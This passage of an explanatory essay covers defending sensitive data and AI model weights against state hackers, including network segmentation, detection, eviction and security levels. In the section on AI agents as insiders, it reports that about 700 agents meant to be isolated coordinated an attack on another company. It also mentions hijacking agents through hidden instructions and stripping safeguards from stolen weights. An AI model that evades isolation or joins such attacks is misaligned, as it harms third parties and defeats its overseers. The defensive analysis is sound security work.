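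The reply is persuasive for data of moderate value, but it fails when the data is valuable enough. If the state valued the data at $100 million, an attempt would be worth $5 million and neither risk of exposure would deter it. The weights of a leading AI model could easily be worth about that much. AI also weakens the reply by making attempts cheaper. An attacker who uses the same tools as thousands of criminals has less to lose if somebody discovers them, and may be harder to identify.

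Schneier is therefore right about the organisations with the most to lose, but too sweeping about the rest. He also wrote that good security makes many attacks "harder, costlier and riskier" and may completely protect an organisation against less skilled attackers. A company that holds something a leading state badly wants should expect an intruder to get in eventually and plan for it. It should not spend less on keeping intruders out as a result, because every weakness it removes forces the attacker to make more attempts and gives the company more chances to notice them. Nor does the likelihood of a break-in excuse a company that suffers one, as the board's verdict on Microsoft shows.

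An intruder who controls one employee's laptop still has to find the data, gain the right to read it, and copy it out before anybody intervenes. If an intruder has a 10% chance of doing all of that, an attacker with a 90% chance of getting in has a 9% chance of stealing the data.

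## Limiting what an intruder can reach

Suppose an intruder controls a salesperson's laptop at the AI company with the biology laboratory, and wants the laboratory's unpublished dataset. The company has a flat network, in which every machine can connect to every other, so the laptop can reach the server that holds the dataset. The salesperson's account can't open the files, so the intruder looks for an account that can. Every laptop in the company has the same administrator password. The intruder uses it to take over a colleague's machine, where a technician signed in last week and left credentials behind. Because file permissions are the only barrier protecting the dataset, the intruder can use the technician's credentials to copy all of it.

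To protect the dataset, the company has to design its network as if that laptop were already compromised. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses "zero trust" for designs that assume intruders are already inside and give nobody access just for being on the internal network.

NIST Special Publication 800-172 is the official American statement of this approach for data that APTs want. Its third revision, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), was published in May 2026. It is for contractors and other outside organisations that hold sensitive but unclassified government data connected with a critical programme or high-value asset. The requirements bind an organisation only if a federal agency writes them into a contract or similar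 agreement, and NIST doesn't expect agencies to choose all of them. In its alert *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), the law firm Wiley counts 80 new controls in the revision, including some on access and on dividing networks.

According to the public draft (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025), an APT may "compromise established defenses despite the best safeguards", so an organisation needs an architecture that is hard to penetrate, operations that detect intruders and limit the damage, and the ability to keep working during an attack and recover afterwards. The draft lists the effect each requirement should have on an attacker, but it doesn't measure how often the requirements work. CISA's red teams provide some evidence on that.

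### Less data in fewer places

The draft requires organisations to delete information once they stop needing it, which leaves less for an intruder to steal. This includes information about the systems themselves, because old network plans help an intruder navigate the network. A company can often let its payment processor store card numbers and keep only reference numbers that are useless to a thief, although it then depends on the processor's security.

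Keeping fewer copies of a dataset also reduces the risk of theft. If a dataset is stored in ten places, each with an independent 2% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance that a thief gets at least one copy is 18%, compared with 2% for a single copy. But a company that gathers all its datasets into one store creates a more valuable target, which needs better protection than any of the old stores had.

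Data can stay in one place only if people work on it there. Ross and Pillitteri recommend "thin nodes", machines with very little storage and few functions. A researcher sees the data on the screen while the files stay on the server. This is inconvenient on a train or a slow connection. A researcher who wants to recheck an old result may also find that somebody has deleted the raw data.

People copy protected data when they export a spreadsheet to work on at home or fill a test database with real records. Backups are copies too, and they are especially easy to forget. If the protected server's backups go to the ordinary office backup system, an intruder on the office network can read the dataset without access to the server. Data that the company has deleted may also survive in old backups until those backups expire.

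### A boundary around the valuable systems

Lateral movement is one of the most common things intruders do after getting in, according to NSA's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024). The company can hinder it by putting the dataset's server on a separate network, behind a gateway that blocks every connection not expressly allowed. The gateway can also restrict outgoing traffic, which is particularly useful for protecting files as large as model weights.

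Older gateways follow fixed rules about network addresses, so a machine with an approved address can connect no matter who is using it. CISA recommends newer gateways that also consider factors such as the user's role, the time and the location, and keep checking throughout the connection. If a researcher's session suddenly moves to another country, the gateway can cut it off.

Separation can also be physical. The draft's options range from separate racks in the same room to separate rooms or sites. In its example, an airliner's control systems can run on a physically separate network from the in-flight entertainment. Separation can save money too, because an organisation that isolates its most sensitive systems may be able to apply the strictest requirements only to them.

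In a test of a US federal agency, CISA's red team broke into an unpatched web server in a part of the network that ran Oracle's Solaris operating system. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reports that the team lacked the credentials to cross into the Windows part. But phishing gave the team a separate foothold there, and it found administrators' credentials that let it move freely. The barrier between the two parts held, but it protected very little once the team had another way in.

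In a 2022 test of a large infrastructure operator, CISA's red team moved between several sites and reached systems next to the most sensitive ones (CISA, 2023). Multifactor sign-in prompts kept the team out of one sensitive system. The team had a workable plan for getting into a second but ran out of time, and time would have been less of a constraint for a state attacker.

Before putting up a boundary, the company has to find out which connections people's work depends on, or it will break things that nobody knew were connected. Once the boundary is up, staff have to sign in again at the gateway and wait for it to check the files they bring across.

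Each exception to the rules weakens the boundary. For example, someone may open a connection so that a supplier can make a repair, then never close it. The draft recommends recording what each internal connection is for, ending it when a set condition is met, and regularly reviewing whether the company still needs it. Even security testing can leave an opening. In a case described in WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, CISA's red team got into an organisation through a web shell, a small program for controlling a server through its website, left over from another firm's security assessment. The team then took over the organisation's main network and several sensitive systems.

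### Access for one task at a time

An account should give its owner access only to what they need for the current task, and only until the task is finished. A researcher who needs a dataset, for example, requests access and gives a reason, and the access expires automatically after perhaps four hours.

Suppose 50 researchers each need the dataset for four hours a week. If they all have permanent access, an intruder can use any of the 50 accounts at any time. With temporary access, only about one account is open at a time on average (50 × 4 ÷ 168 ≈ 1.2). This helps most against an intruder in a hurry. An intruder who has compromised a researcher's laptop and can wait for the next approved session will get the same access as the researcher, though only to the files for that task.

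If approval takes a day, people will ask for extra access in case they need it later, so the company has to answer routine requests within minutes. People also accumulate permissions as they change jobs. Many companies grant access by role, which is easier than setting permissions for each person, but Ross and Pillitteri warn that a role can give people more access than their work requires. A company can also limit what each person knows by dividing sensitive knowledge among its staff.

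### A second person for bulk copies

A researcher may look at individual records all day but rarely needs to copy the entire dataset, so the company can set the server to hold any bulk export until a second authorised person approves it from their own account. This helps against both stolen credentials and dishonest employees, because someone with one account still needs the other. If an intruder has an independent 5% chance of controlling each of two accounts, the chance of controlling both is 0.25%.

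A limit on exports has to apply to the total copied over time. If the dataset has a million records and only exports of 1,000 or more need approval, an intruder can copy all of them in 1,002 requests of up to 999 records each. A weekly limit on each account's total would stop this.

The second person has to be available and understand the request. The draft suggests rotating this duty so that two people are less likely to collude, and thinking in advance about emergencies in which waiting for approval would endanger the public. It also includes a two-person rule for deleting backups.

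Under a two-person approval rule, approvers who see dozens of harmless requests a week tend to stop reading them. Companies also exempt automated jobs, such as the nightly backup, because nobody is awake to approve them, and an intruder who takes over such a job can copy everything without a second person's approval. The rule also fails if an intruder can take over the system that manages both people's accounts.

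### The systems that run everything else

Most companies manage their machines and accounts, which together form a domain, through a central directory such as Microsoft's Active Directory. Anyone who controls the directory can reset both approvers' passwords or create two new approvers. Security staff call systems with this much power "tier zero".

eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes tests of two American organisations that CISA published in August 2026. One organisation's security team stopped the first intrusion within minutes, so the testers continued from an assumed foothold inside. In the end they took over the entire domain at both organisations, and reached sensitive business systems and cloud services. Two organisations are a tiny sample, but the first shows that a company can be good at catching intruders on the way in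 and still have weak barriers inside.

The testers' methods included using default passwords and exploiting Active Directory's certificate service, which issues digital proofs of identity, according to SC Media's *CISA red team finds critical infrastructure vulnerabilities*. Kutscher reports that criminals have also exploited certificates, using badly configured templates to create administrator accounts that the company's regular password changes don't affect.

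Virtual machines create a similar risk. A company can run many of them on one physical computer, each behaving like a separate machine. Ransomware gangs attack the software that runs the virtual machines, which lets them bypass the defences inside each one and disable all the machines at once. A firewall between two virtual machines does not stop an attacker who controls the computer they both run on.

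The laboratory should therefore have its own directory, separate from the office's. Administrators should use special accounts on machines without email or web browsing, and every laptop should have a different administrator password. With these measures, administrators have to carry a second laptop and maintain a second directory, and repairs take longer.

Under pressure, people go back to sharing accounts. If six administrators share an account, they put off changing the password because all six would have to learn the new one. People who leave still know the password, and the logs don't show who used the account. A technician who signs in to a salesperson's laptop with a powerful account to save ten minutes recreates the weakness that the intruder exploited in the flat network.

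### What encryption does and does not stop

A thief who steals an encrypted laptop or backup disk can't read it without the key. Encryption also protects data crossing a network. Kutscher describes how spies have broken into routers and other network equipment and read sensitive data and unencrypted passwords passing through it, without having to break into a server.

A program has to decrypt data before using it. When a researcher opens an encrypted dataset, the server checks the account and sends readable data. It does the same for an intruder using that account. In the 2023 theft of Microsoft email, the servers accepted forged tokens and gave the attackers readable mail.

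Encryption protects data better when the company keeps the keys on a different system. An intruder who takes over the storage server then gets only encrypted files. This protection disappears if somebody leaves a copy of the keys on the storage server. The company also has to look after the keys, since losing them means losing the data.

Data is normally unencrypted in a computer's memory while a program is working on it, so an intruder who controls the computer can read it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside a protected area, or enclave, and decrypts the data only inside it. The processor also provides a signed record of the program running in the enclave, so the data's owner can check that it is the right one before releasing the key. An intruder with an administrator's credentials can then shut the program down but shouldn't be able to read its data.

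In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields what would most improve AI security. Using confidential computing to protect model weights, code and data ranked fourth in importance.

An enclave doesn't stop an intruder from misusing a legitimate account, because the program inside it still has to give authorised users their results. A bug in that program can also leak data. The data's owner has to trust the processor too. In 2018, researchers read data inside Intel's enclaves with an attack they named Foreshadow, which exploited a flaw in how the chips ran instructions ahead of time. Others have since attacked enclaves with equipment connected to a computer's memory, so companies still need to control who can physically get to the machines.

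### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent with company credentials is an insider, so the company should limit its access as it would an employee's. An attacker may be able to take control of an agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads, and agents sometimes do harmful things that nobody asked for. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on another company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

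Each agent should therefore have its own account, not a copy of an employee's, and lose its access when the task ends. A human, rather than a second agent, should approve its bulk exports, because another agent running on the same model may make the same mistake or fall for the same trick. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked detailed permissions for agents third in importance. One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, as the paper discloses, but the ranking is consistent with what happened in July.

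### One laptop and four barriers

Now suppose the company has taken all these measures, and the intruder starts from the salesperson's laptop again.

| What the intruder needs | Flat network | Divided network |
|---|---|---|
| A connection to the dataset's server | Any laptop has one | Take over a laboratory machine |
| An account that can open the files | Find a technician's credentials | Hijack a session that a researcher opened with a security key |
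| Permission at that moment | The technician always has it | Wait for an approved task |
| A copy of the whole dataset | Nothing prevents it | Deceive a second person |

The flat network has one barrier and the divided network has four. If an intruder has a 50% chance of getting past each barrier, the chance of stealing the dataset is 50% on the flat network and about 6% on the divided one. An intruder who starts on a researcher's laptop has already passed the first barrier, so the chance on the divided network is about 13%.

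But suppose the company has forgotten an old administrator account that works in both the office and the laboratory, and the salesperson's intruder has a 30% chance of finding it. The chance of theft rises from 6% to 34%. Adding a fifth barrier would reduce it only to 32%, while closing the account would bring it back to 6%. Once a company has divided its network, looking for shortcuts like this one may be a better use of time than adding barriers.

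A skilled attacker might also have a much better than even chance of passing each barrier, as AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests. If that chance were 90%, an intruder would get past all four barriers 66% of the time unless somebody noticed and intervened.

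## Detecting and removing an intruder

Suppose the company with four barriers also has a 30% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each one. The chance that a skilled intruder reaches the data then falls from 66% to 16%, or (0.9 × 0.7)⁴. An attacker outside the network can fail many times and keep trying, but an intruder inside it has to take each step without anybody noticing, so every extra step helps the defender.

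This calculation assumes that the company can see every step. Skilled intruders look for places where it can't.

### The kill chain

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven stages. It calls the sequence a "kill chain", a military term, because a failure at any stage interrupts the whole process.

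| Stage | What the attacker does | What the defender might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches staff and systems | Odd patterns of visits to the company's website |
| Weaponization | Packs an exploit and a backdoor into a file | Nothing at the time, but the file may contain traces of the tools that made it |
| Delivery | Sends the file by email, website or USB stick | A strange email, if the recipient reports it |
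| Exploitation | Gets the code to run | A document reader starting another program |
| Installation | Installs the backdoor | A new program that starts with the machine |
| Command and control | Connects the backdoor to a server | Regular connections to an unfamiliar address |
| Actions on objectives | Explores the network and copies data | Unusual sign-ins, file access and transfers |

On 3 March 2009, five Lockheed employees received an email about an aerospace conference. The attached PDF exploited a flaw that Adobe had announced but not yet patched. The next day, the same sender sent a similar email carrying the same backdoor. Lockheed's analysts blocked both emails and recorded everything they could about them.

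On 23 March the attacker sent a PowerPoint file under the title "Celebrities Without Makeup". It exploited a zero-day that Microsoft did not acknowledge for another ten days and did not patch until May. The sender, recipients and exploit were new, but the attacker had connected to the webmail service from the same internet address as on 4 March and had reused the backdoor. Lockheed recognised the address and the backdoor and stopped the attack.

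To detect an intruder, a company has to study the attacks it blocks. If a filter stops a malicious email and nobody examines the attachment, the company won't recognise the same backdoor when it arrives another way.

Hutchins and colleagues concluded that persistent attackers have no inherent advantage, because each attempt gives the defender more to recognise. Their evidence is one success that their company chose to publish, and it depended on the attacker reusing things from earlier attempts. They thought attackers had to do this to keep intrusions economical. One countermeasure also breaks the chain for only a single attempt, since an APT will start another.

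Some intruders skip most stages of an attack. The group that stole email hosted by Microsoft in 2023 forged its own sign-in tokens, so it didn't need to send the State Department a malicious file or install a backdoor. The department could detect the intrusion only at the last stage, when the group was already reading its email.

### Fourteen days and 122 days

In the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days for espionage and also for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get themselves hired under false identities. Mandiant attributes most of the overall rise to these two kinds of case. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it observed, twice their share in 2024, so the longer median doesn't necessarily mean that defenders got worse at detection.

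Victims were the first to detect the intrusion in 52% of cases, up from 43%. Outsiders told them in 34% and the attackers in the other 14%. Among ransomware victims, 44% learned of the break-in from the attacker. Ransomware shortens the median time to detection partly because the criminals announce themselves. Spies try to stay hidden, so their victims have to notice the intrusion or wait for an outsider to tell them.

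These figures cover only the cases that Mandiant was called to or learned of. A company that catches an intruder within an hour seldom needs outside investigators, so the overall median is too long. For espionage, the bigger problem is probably that nobody can measure the dwell time of an undiscovered intrusion. If half of all espionage intrusions were never discovered, and all of those lasted longer than the published median of 122 days, then three quarters of all espionage intrusions would have lasted longer than 122 days.

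Even 14 days is too slow to prevent many thefts. ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. To stop them, a company would have to detect them and respond within that time.

### What 90 days of logs can't show

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records activity on laptops and servers and flags anything suspicious. It usually can't run on firewalls, remote-access gateways and other network appliances, which is where intruders install the BRICKSTORM backdoor. *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), a joint report by CISA, NSA and Canada's Cyber Centre, attributes the backdoor's use to Chinese state-sponsored groups, whose victims are mainly government bodies and IT companies.

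*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) found that these intruders went undetected for 393 days on average. A few very long cases may have raised that average, but long stays are clearly possible. In one case that CISA helped investigate, the intruders had access from April 2024 until at least September 2025, according to ITPro's *Chinese hackers are using stealthy and resilient Brickstorm malware*.

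Many companies delete their logs after 90 days. If such a company finds an intruder 393 days after the break-in, its oldest log is from day 303. It has no record of how the intruder got in or what they took during the first ten months. For this reason, Yoder and colleagues often could not determine how an intruder first got in. The company then doesn't know which weakness to fix, and it may have to tell its customers to assume the worst about what was stolen.

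Mandiant advises keeping administrative logs from network devices for at least a year. That is a big improvement, but a year of logs would still miss the first 28 days of an average BRICKSTORM case. These logs mostly record sign-ins and changes to settings, so keeping them for two or three years should be affordable. Intruders delete logs on the machines they control, so the company also has to send the logs to a separate system immediately. It has to set an alert for any device that stops sending them, too.

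Old backups can supply some of the missing evidence. In several cases the intruders had already removed BRICKSTORM, and investigators found it only in backups of the machines.

### Behaviour that doesn't belong

Traditional security products look for signatures, patterns that identify known malware. Defenders also share lists of the internet addresses that attackers have used. Yoder and colleagues never saw the BRICKSTORM intruders use the same server name or malware sample against two victims, so a list compiled at one company would not have helped the next. Signatures were still useful when defenders searched their appliances, where rules that looked for code the samples had in common were the most effective way to find BRICKSTORM.

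Behavioural detection looks for actions that are unusual for a particular machine or account. An appliance's management address should normally contact only its manufacturer, for updates and crash reports, so a lasting connection to any other address is very suspicious. Appliances should also rarely sign in to Windows computers. The defender first has to list the innocent exceptions, such as a gateway that looks up staff accounts or a scanner that checks for missing patches.

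This approach can catch intruders who use no malware on the machine they are stealing from. In at least two cases, the BRICKSTORM group used the software that manages virtual machines to copy important servers, including domain controllers, which hold the company's account database. The group never switched the copies on, so the security software inside them never ran. The group could then extract the passwords from the copied disk. In one log that Yoder and colleagues published, the intruder deleted the copy 28 minutes after starting to make it. Administrators seldom copy a domain controller, so a company can investigate every copy.

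### The arithmetic of false alarms

Most behaviour is harder to judge. Suppose a company's employees open files on its servers in 10,000 separate sessions a day, and an intruder has one session on each of ten days in the year. The company can choose between a sensitive detector, which catches more of the intruder's sessions, and a selective one, which raises far fewer false alarms.

| | Sensitive detector | Selective detector |
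|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging the intruder's session | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of flagging an innocent session | 1% | 0.01% |
| False alarms a year | 36,500 | 365 |
| Expected real alerts a year | 9 | 5 |
| Real alerts as a share of all alerts | 1 in about 4,060 | 1 in 74 |
| Time to check them, at ten minutes each | About 6,100 hours | About 62 hours |

The sensitive detector's alerts would occupy three or four people full-time, and almost everything they checked would be innocent, even though the detector sounds accurate. They would soon start closing alerts without reading them. State Department analysts with that habit could have missed the 2023 email theft.

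The selective detector misses half of the intruder's sessions, yet it has a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one of the ten (1 − 0.5¹⁰). It is the better choice against an intruder who stays for months, but a poor one against an intruder who can copy everything in one session, because it would miss that session half the time. The calculation assumes that the chance of detection in each session is independent of the others. If the detector can't recognise the intruder's method, it will miss all ten.

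### Decoys

A decoy produces almost no false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it. The defender might put a file called "merger terms" on a server, or leave a decoy administrator password on a laptop, and set an alert for when anyone opens the file or tries the password. Hutchins and colleagues listed a honeypot, which is a whole decoy system, as a way to deceive an intruder at the last stage of the kill chain.

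Fake credentials work well against lateral movement because intruders have to try the credentials they find. If an intruder collects 20 passwords, five of them decoys, and tries three at random, the chance of using at least one decoy is 60%. In one BRICKSTORM case the intruders used credentials from a password store they had opened, and in another they used credentials from a script they had read. A decoy in either place might have exposed them, though Yoder and colleagues don't report that any victim had one.

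An intruder who follows a real administrator's habits may never touch a decoy. A decoy account that nobody has ever used looks suspicious, so the defender has to give it a plausible history. Backup software and security scanners also open decoy files, and the defender has to exclude these programs without creating an exception that an intruder could use.

### Removing every foothold at once

If a targeted intruder has several footholds in a company's network, disconnecting one infected machine mostly just warns the intruder. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory written with agencies from 12 other countries, recommends learning the full extent of the intruders' access where possible and then removing all of it simultaneously. These intruders often break into mail servers or administrators' accounts to see whether anyone has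 detected them, so the people planning the removal have to communicate outside the compromised network.

The BRICKSTORM intruders typically worked through one infected appliance and kept two or more others in reserve. If an investigation has an 80% chance of finding each of three footholds, it has a 51% chance of finding them all. In one case the intruders planted another backdoor after the victim had started investigating, and set it to stay silent until a date months later.

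In September 2025, the security company Volexity was helping a victim whose network had been compromised for at least 18 months. After the first clean-up, the intruders signed in to the firewall with an administrator's stolen credentials, used it to regain remote access, and installed new malware on a storage device. The Hacker News' *VerdantBamboo Deploys BSD Variant* (2026) reports that Volexity then found BRICKSTORM malware on a firewall belonging to the company that managed the victim's IT. The intruders had probably first got in through that company, so the victim could not have blocked this route by cleaning only its own network.

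CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) shows how disruptive a full eviction is. CISA wrote it for federal agencies where the SolarWinds intruders had gone on to do more than install the first backdoor. After investigating, an agency had to carry out these steps in order:

1. Disconnect the whole network from the internet.
2. Reset, twice, the account that Windows uses to issue its internal sign-in tickets. Windows also accepts the previous key, so one reset would leave forged tickets working.
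3. Delete the malware found during the investigation.
4. Check the software on network devices and reinstall it if possible.
5. Remove any second-factor devices that nobody can account for.
6. Rebuild the machines the intruder altered.
7. Regain control of the central directory, with separate accounts and machines for administrators.
8. Change all passwords and keys.

CISA expected agencies to be offline for three to five days. It warned that if an intruder had administrators' credentials, repairing individual machines or accounts would probably not be enough. Alder, who edits The HIPAA Journal, reports that the guidance also called for about 60 days of extra vigilance afterwards, because these intruders had shown "extreme patience". That period would end before a backdoor with a three-month timer activated.

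The intruder can keep stealing while the defender waits, so NSA's advisory tells defenders to balance a full eviction against the damage done in the meantime. A company should still disconnect a laptop with ordinary malware at once. If there are signs of a spy on a network appliance, it usually makes sense to investigate quietly first, unless the intruder is about to copy something whose loss would be permanent. The defender can also slow outgoing transfers, another measure in Lockheed's scheme, which delays the intruder and may look like an ordinary network fault.

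### Malware that AI rebuilds

Defenders have traditionally made espionage more expensive by detecting an attacker's tools. Once security companies had a signature for a piece of malware, its makers had to spend time and money on a new version. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006, that used Claude to automate this work. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports linking the operation to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the group behind the SolarWinds attack.

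The group's AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware, and they were designed to repeat this until no product detected it. They then placed the new version on servers, ready for use. Other AI workflows registered web addresses, set up the machines that sent phishing emails, and watched for successful break-ins. The human operator intervened mainly to adjust the instructions.

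Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations among the group's targets, mainly governments, armed forces and defence companies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone parts. It also stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built, including details of an unannounced product.

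Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", because a capable attacker can now get around a new detection faster than defenders can produce one. It qualifies this with "at least in theory" and elsewhere limits the problem to defenders who rely only on static detections. It doesn't report how long attackers took to rebuild their tools or how often the new versions escaped detection at a real victim.

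With that qualification, the conclusion is convincing for signatures. An attacker can get commercial security products and test malware against them privately, and AI makes each new version easy to produce. Some of the group's malware also stopped the victim's computer from receiving security updates, so a new signature would never have reached it. The case also weakens Lockheed's argument. Hutchins and colleagues expected attackers to reuse tools and addresses because replacing everything was too expensive, but GTG-20006 had automated much of that replacement.

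The conclusion is less convincing for behavioural detection, because a rebuilt program still has to contact a server, and the group still had to export mailboxes and register its own devices on victims' accounts. A company can watch for all of these actions, and for computers that stop updating. The group also couldn't test its methods against a particular victim's decoys or private alerts, as it could against a commercial product.

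Defenders also have AI. Mandiant calls it a "force multiplier" for security teams but gives no measurement of the effect. In the false-alarm example, suppose an AI system reviewed the sensitive detector's alerts and dismissed 99% of the false ones and 10% of the real ones. People would then have to review 365 false alarms and about eight real alerts a year. The selective detector would give them five real alerts for the same amount of work. This benefit depends on whether real systems are that accurate, and an intruder could make them less accurate by planting misleading text in the logs they read.

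The available figures don't show which side gains more from AI. Victims detected a larger share of intrusions themselves in 2025 than in 2024, but many things besides AI could explain that, and Mandiant's data end before most of the activity Anthropic describes. For now, the case is a good reason for companies to move effort from signatures to behaviour, and to automate the checking of alerts. It also shows that an AI company can sometimes detect an operation that the victims have missed, because Anthropic could see what the group was asking Claude to do. An AI company can't see the requests of a group that runs a downloaded model on its own machines.

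## Protecting AI model weights

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can see what customers ask for, refuse some requests and close accounts. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without this supervision. The copy works immediately, and *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that a competitor could offer it to customers for little more than the cost of running it.

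A thief can also remove the model's safeguards. Many of these are in the weights themselves, and Gekker and colleagues report that researchers have removed them by training a model on relatively few examples, without reducing its abilities. A thief can therefore make a permanently unrestricted version and pass it on, whereas someone who tricks a model with a prompt may get only a few harmful answers. Because leading models have few substitutes and nobody can recall a stolen copy, their weights need exceptionally strong security.

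Weights are easier to guard than many secrets because they are one very large block of data. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, but the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Most users also don't need to read the weights, so the company can put them behind an interface that returns only the model's answers. This is partly why RAND concentrated on weights in its 2024 report.

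### Five levels of protection

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe the protection a system needs against the attacker class of the same number. RAND estimated the minimum measures for each level, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Main additions | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-factor sign-in, access logs, commercial security products | Not specified |
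| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Weights kept only on servers, control over every copy, hardware security keys, outside testers | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by more than one person, a programme against insider threats | Two |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing | Four |
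| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, extremely reliable suppliers | Eight |

A company meets much of SL1 just by using modern devices and cloud services. At this stage, RAND advises buying security products, because a company that writes its own is more likely to add flaws than to remove them.

SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice, applied everywhere. The most important change for the weights is to gather all copies on a few monitored servers, since a company can't protect a copy it has lost track of. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

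At SL3, the company has to assume that an attacker has access or abilities it did not expect. The attacker may be an employee, have a zero-day, or have studied the system longer than the people who built it. The company therefore gives fewer people access to the weights and requires them to use software designed to prevent copying. It also hires an elite red team, shows the team the system's design and code, and has them test what a dishonest employee could do.

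The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5.

### From SL3 to SL4 and SL5

At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware where a failure would expose the weights. A state with many zero-days may be able to take over the computer that runs a software barrier and switch the barrier off, but a limit built into a separate, simpler device should still work. Using such devices may require the company to change how it sets up its data centres.

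SL4 also affects people who never touch the weights. The company vets its investors, occasionally tests employees' integrity, and gives the security team enough authority to resist other departments. The team needs experience dealing with intelligence agencies and must be able to find zero-days itself.

At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection except when the company is using them in production. Even people with approved access must be unable to take large amounts of data out of the room. The company keeps no system for recovering lost encryption keys, because an attacker could use it too. If an important system breaks down, engineers can't connect an outside device to find the fault, even if this prolongs the outage.

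RAND defined security levels SL1 to SL4 by the attacks a system can "likely" thwart, but SL5 only by those it "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart, which include most top-priority state operations. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Some of the necessary equipment didn't exist, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

Extra layers help much less if each one is weak. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting past each independent layer, increasing the number of layers from two (SL3) to eight (SL5) cuts the chance of getting past them all from 25% to 0.4%. If the attacker has a 90% chance at each layer, the overall chance falls only from 81% to 43%.

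AI may already have made SL3's two security layers too weak against the criminal groups they are meant to keep out. RAND recommended four layers at SL4 because states have large supplies of zero-days and other advanced capabilities. Criminal groups may now be able to find many zero-days with AI agents.

### A standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March 2026, turns part of SL5 into detailed requirements. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded a year earlier, produced the draft. Its technical track has about 100 members, including security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also lists chip providers as participants.

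The draft is an overlay on NIST Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls. An overlay keeps NIST's text and adds instructions for a particular use. For example, NIST's control on exfiltration requires an organisation to prevent it and to test whether its defences work. The overlay also requires hardware to cap the amount of data leaving the systems that hold the weights. A company that already follows NIST can easily see what it would have to change. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends overlays, or similar documents called profiles, as the main way to standardise security in AI data centres.

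The first version covers only measures that take years to put in place. A company would also need most of the controls in existing high-security government frameworks, which later versions will match to SL5.

Secure buildings are among the slower protections to put in place. The protected rooms follow American intelligence agencies' specifications for handling secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with shielding to stop equipment leaking radio signals. The rooms have no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an authorised person.

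Hardware takes just as long. AI models run on specialised chips called accelerators. A manufacturer has to design security features into a chip before production starts, so it is too late for a company to request those features once the chip is on sale.

The company also needs time to vet its staff. The draft divides jobs into five levels of sensitivity, and only people cleared for the highest may enter the protected rooms without an escort. At least two of them must be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough to protect against a leading state, and say companies may need the government's help.

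The Task Force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. It is mainly thinking of a company that is close to automating its own AI research.

The company would develop, train and internally use its most sensitive models on a network isolated from the outside world. The weights would sit in "weight enclaves" on this network, each a group of machines in a single building. (In confidential computing, "enclave" instead means a small protected area inside a processor.) Only code that the company had tested and signed could run in a weight enclave. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights would run elsewhere on the isolated network, where researchers and AI models could try out new code more freely.

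### Capping the data that leaves

If a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and a hardware device limits all outgoing data to 10 megabits per second, copying the weights out over that connection would take at least 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. Even an intruder with every password in the company could not copy them faster without defeating the device.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a small model 16-fold with little loss of ability. Compression at that ratio would shorten a 9.3-day theft to about 14 hours. If the company has a 10% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, its overall chance of noticing would fall from about 62% to 6%. To make the theft take 9.3 days again, the company would have to cut its transfer limit from 10 to 0.625 megabits per second. A company should therefore base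 its limit on the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief, rather than on the size of its own file. For a leading model, the right compression factor could be higher or lower than 16.

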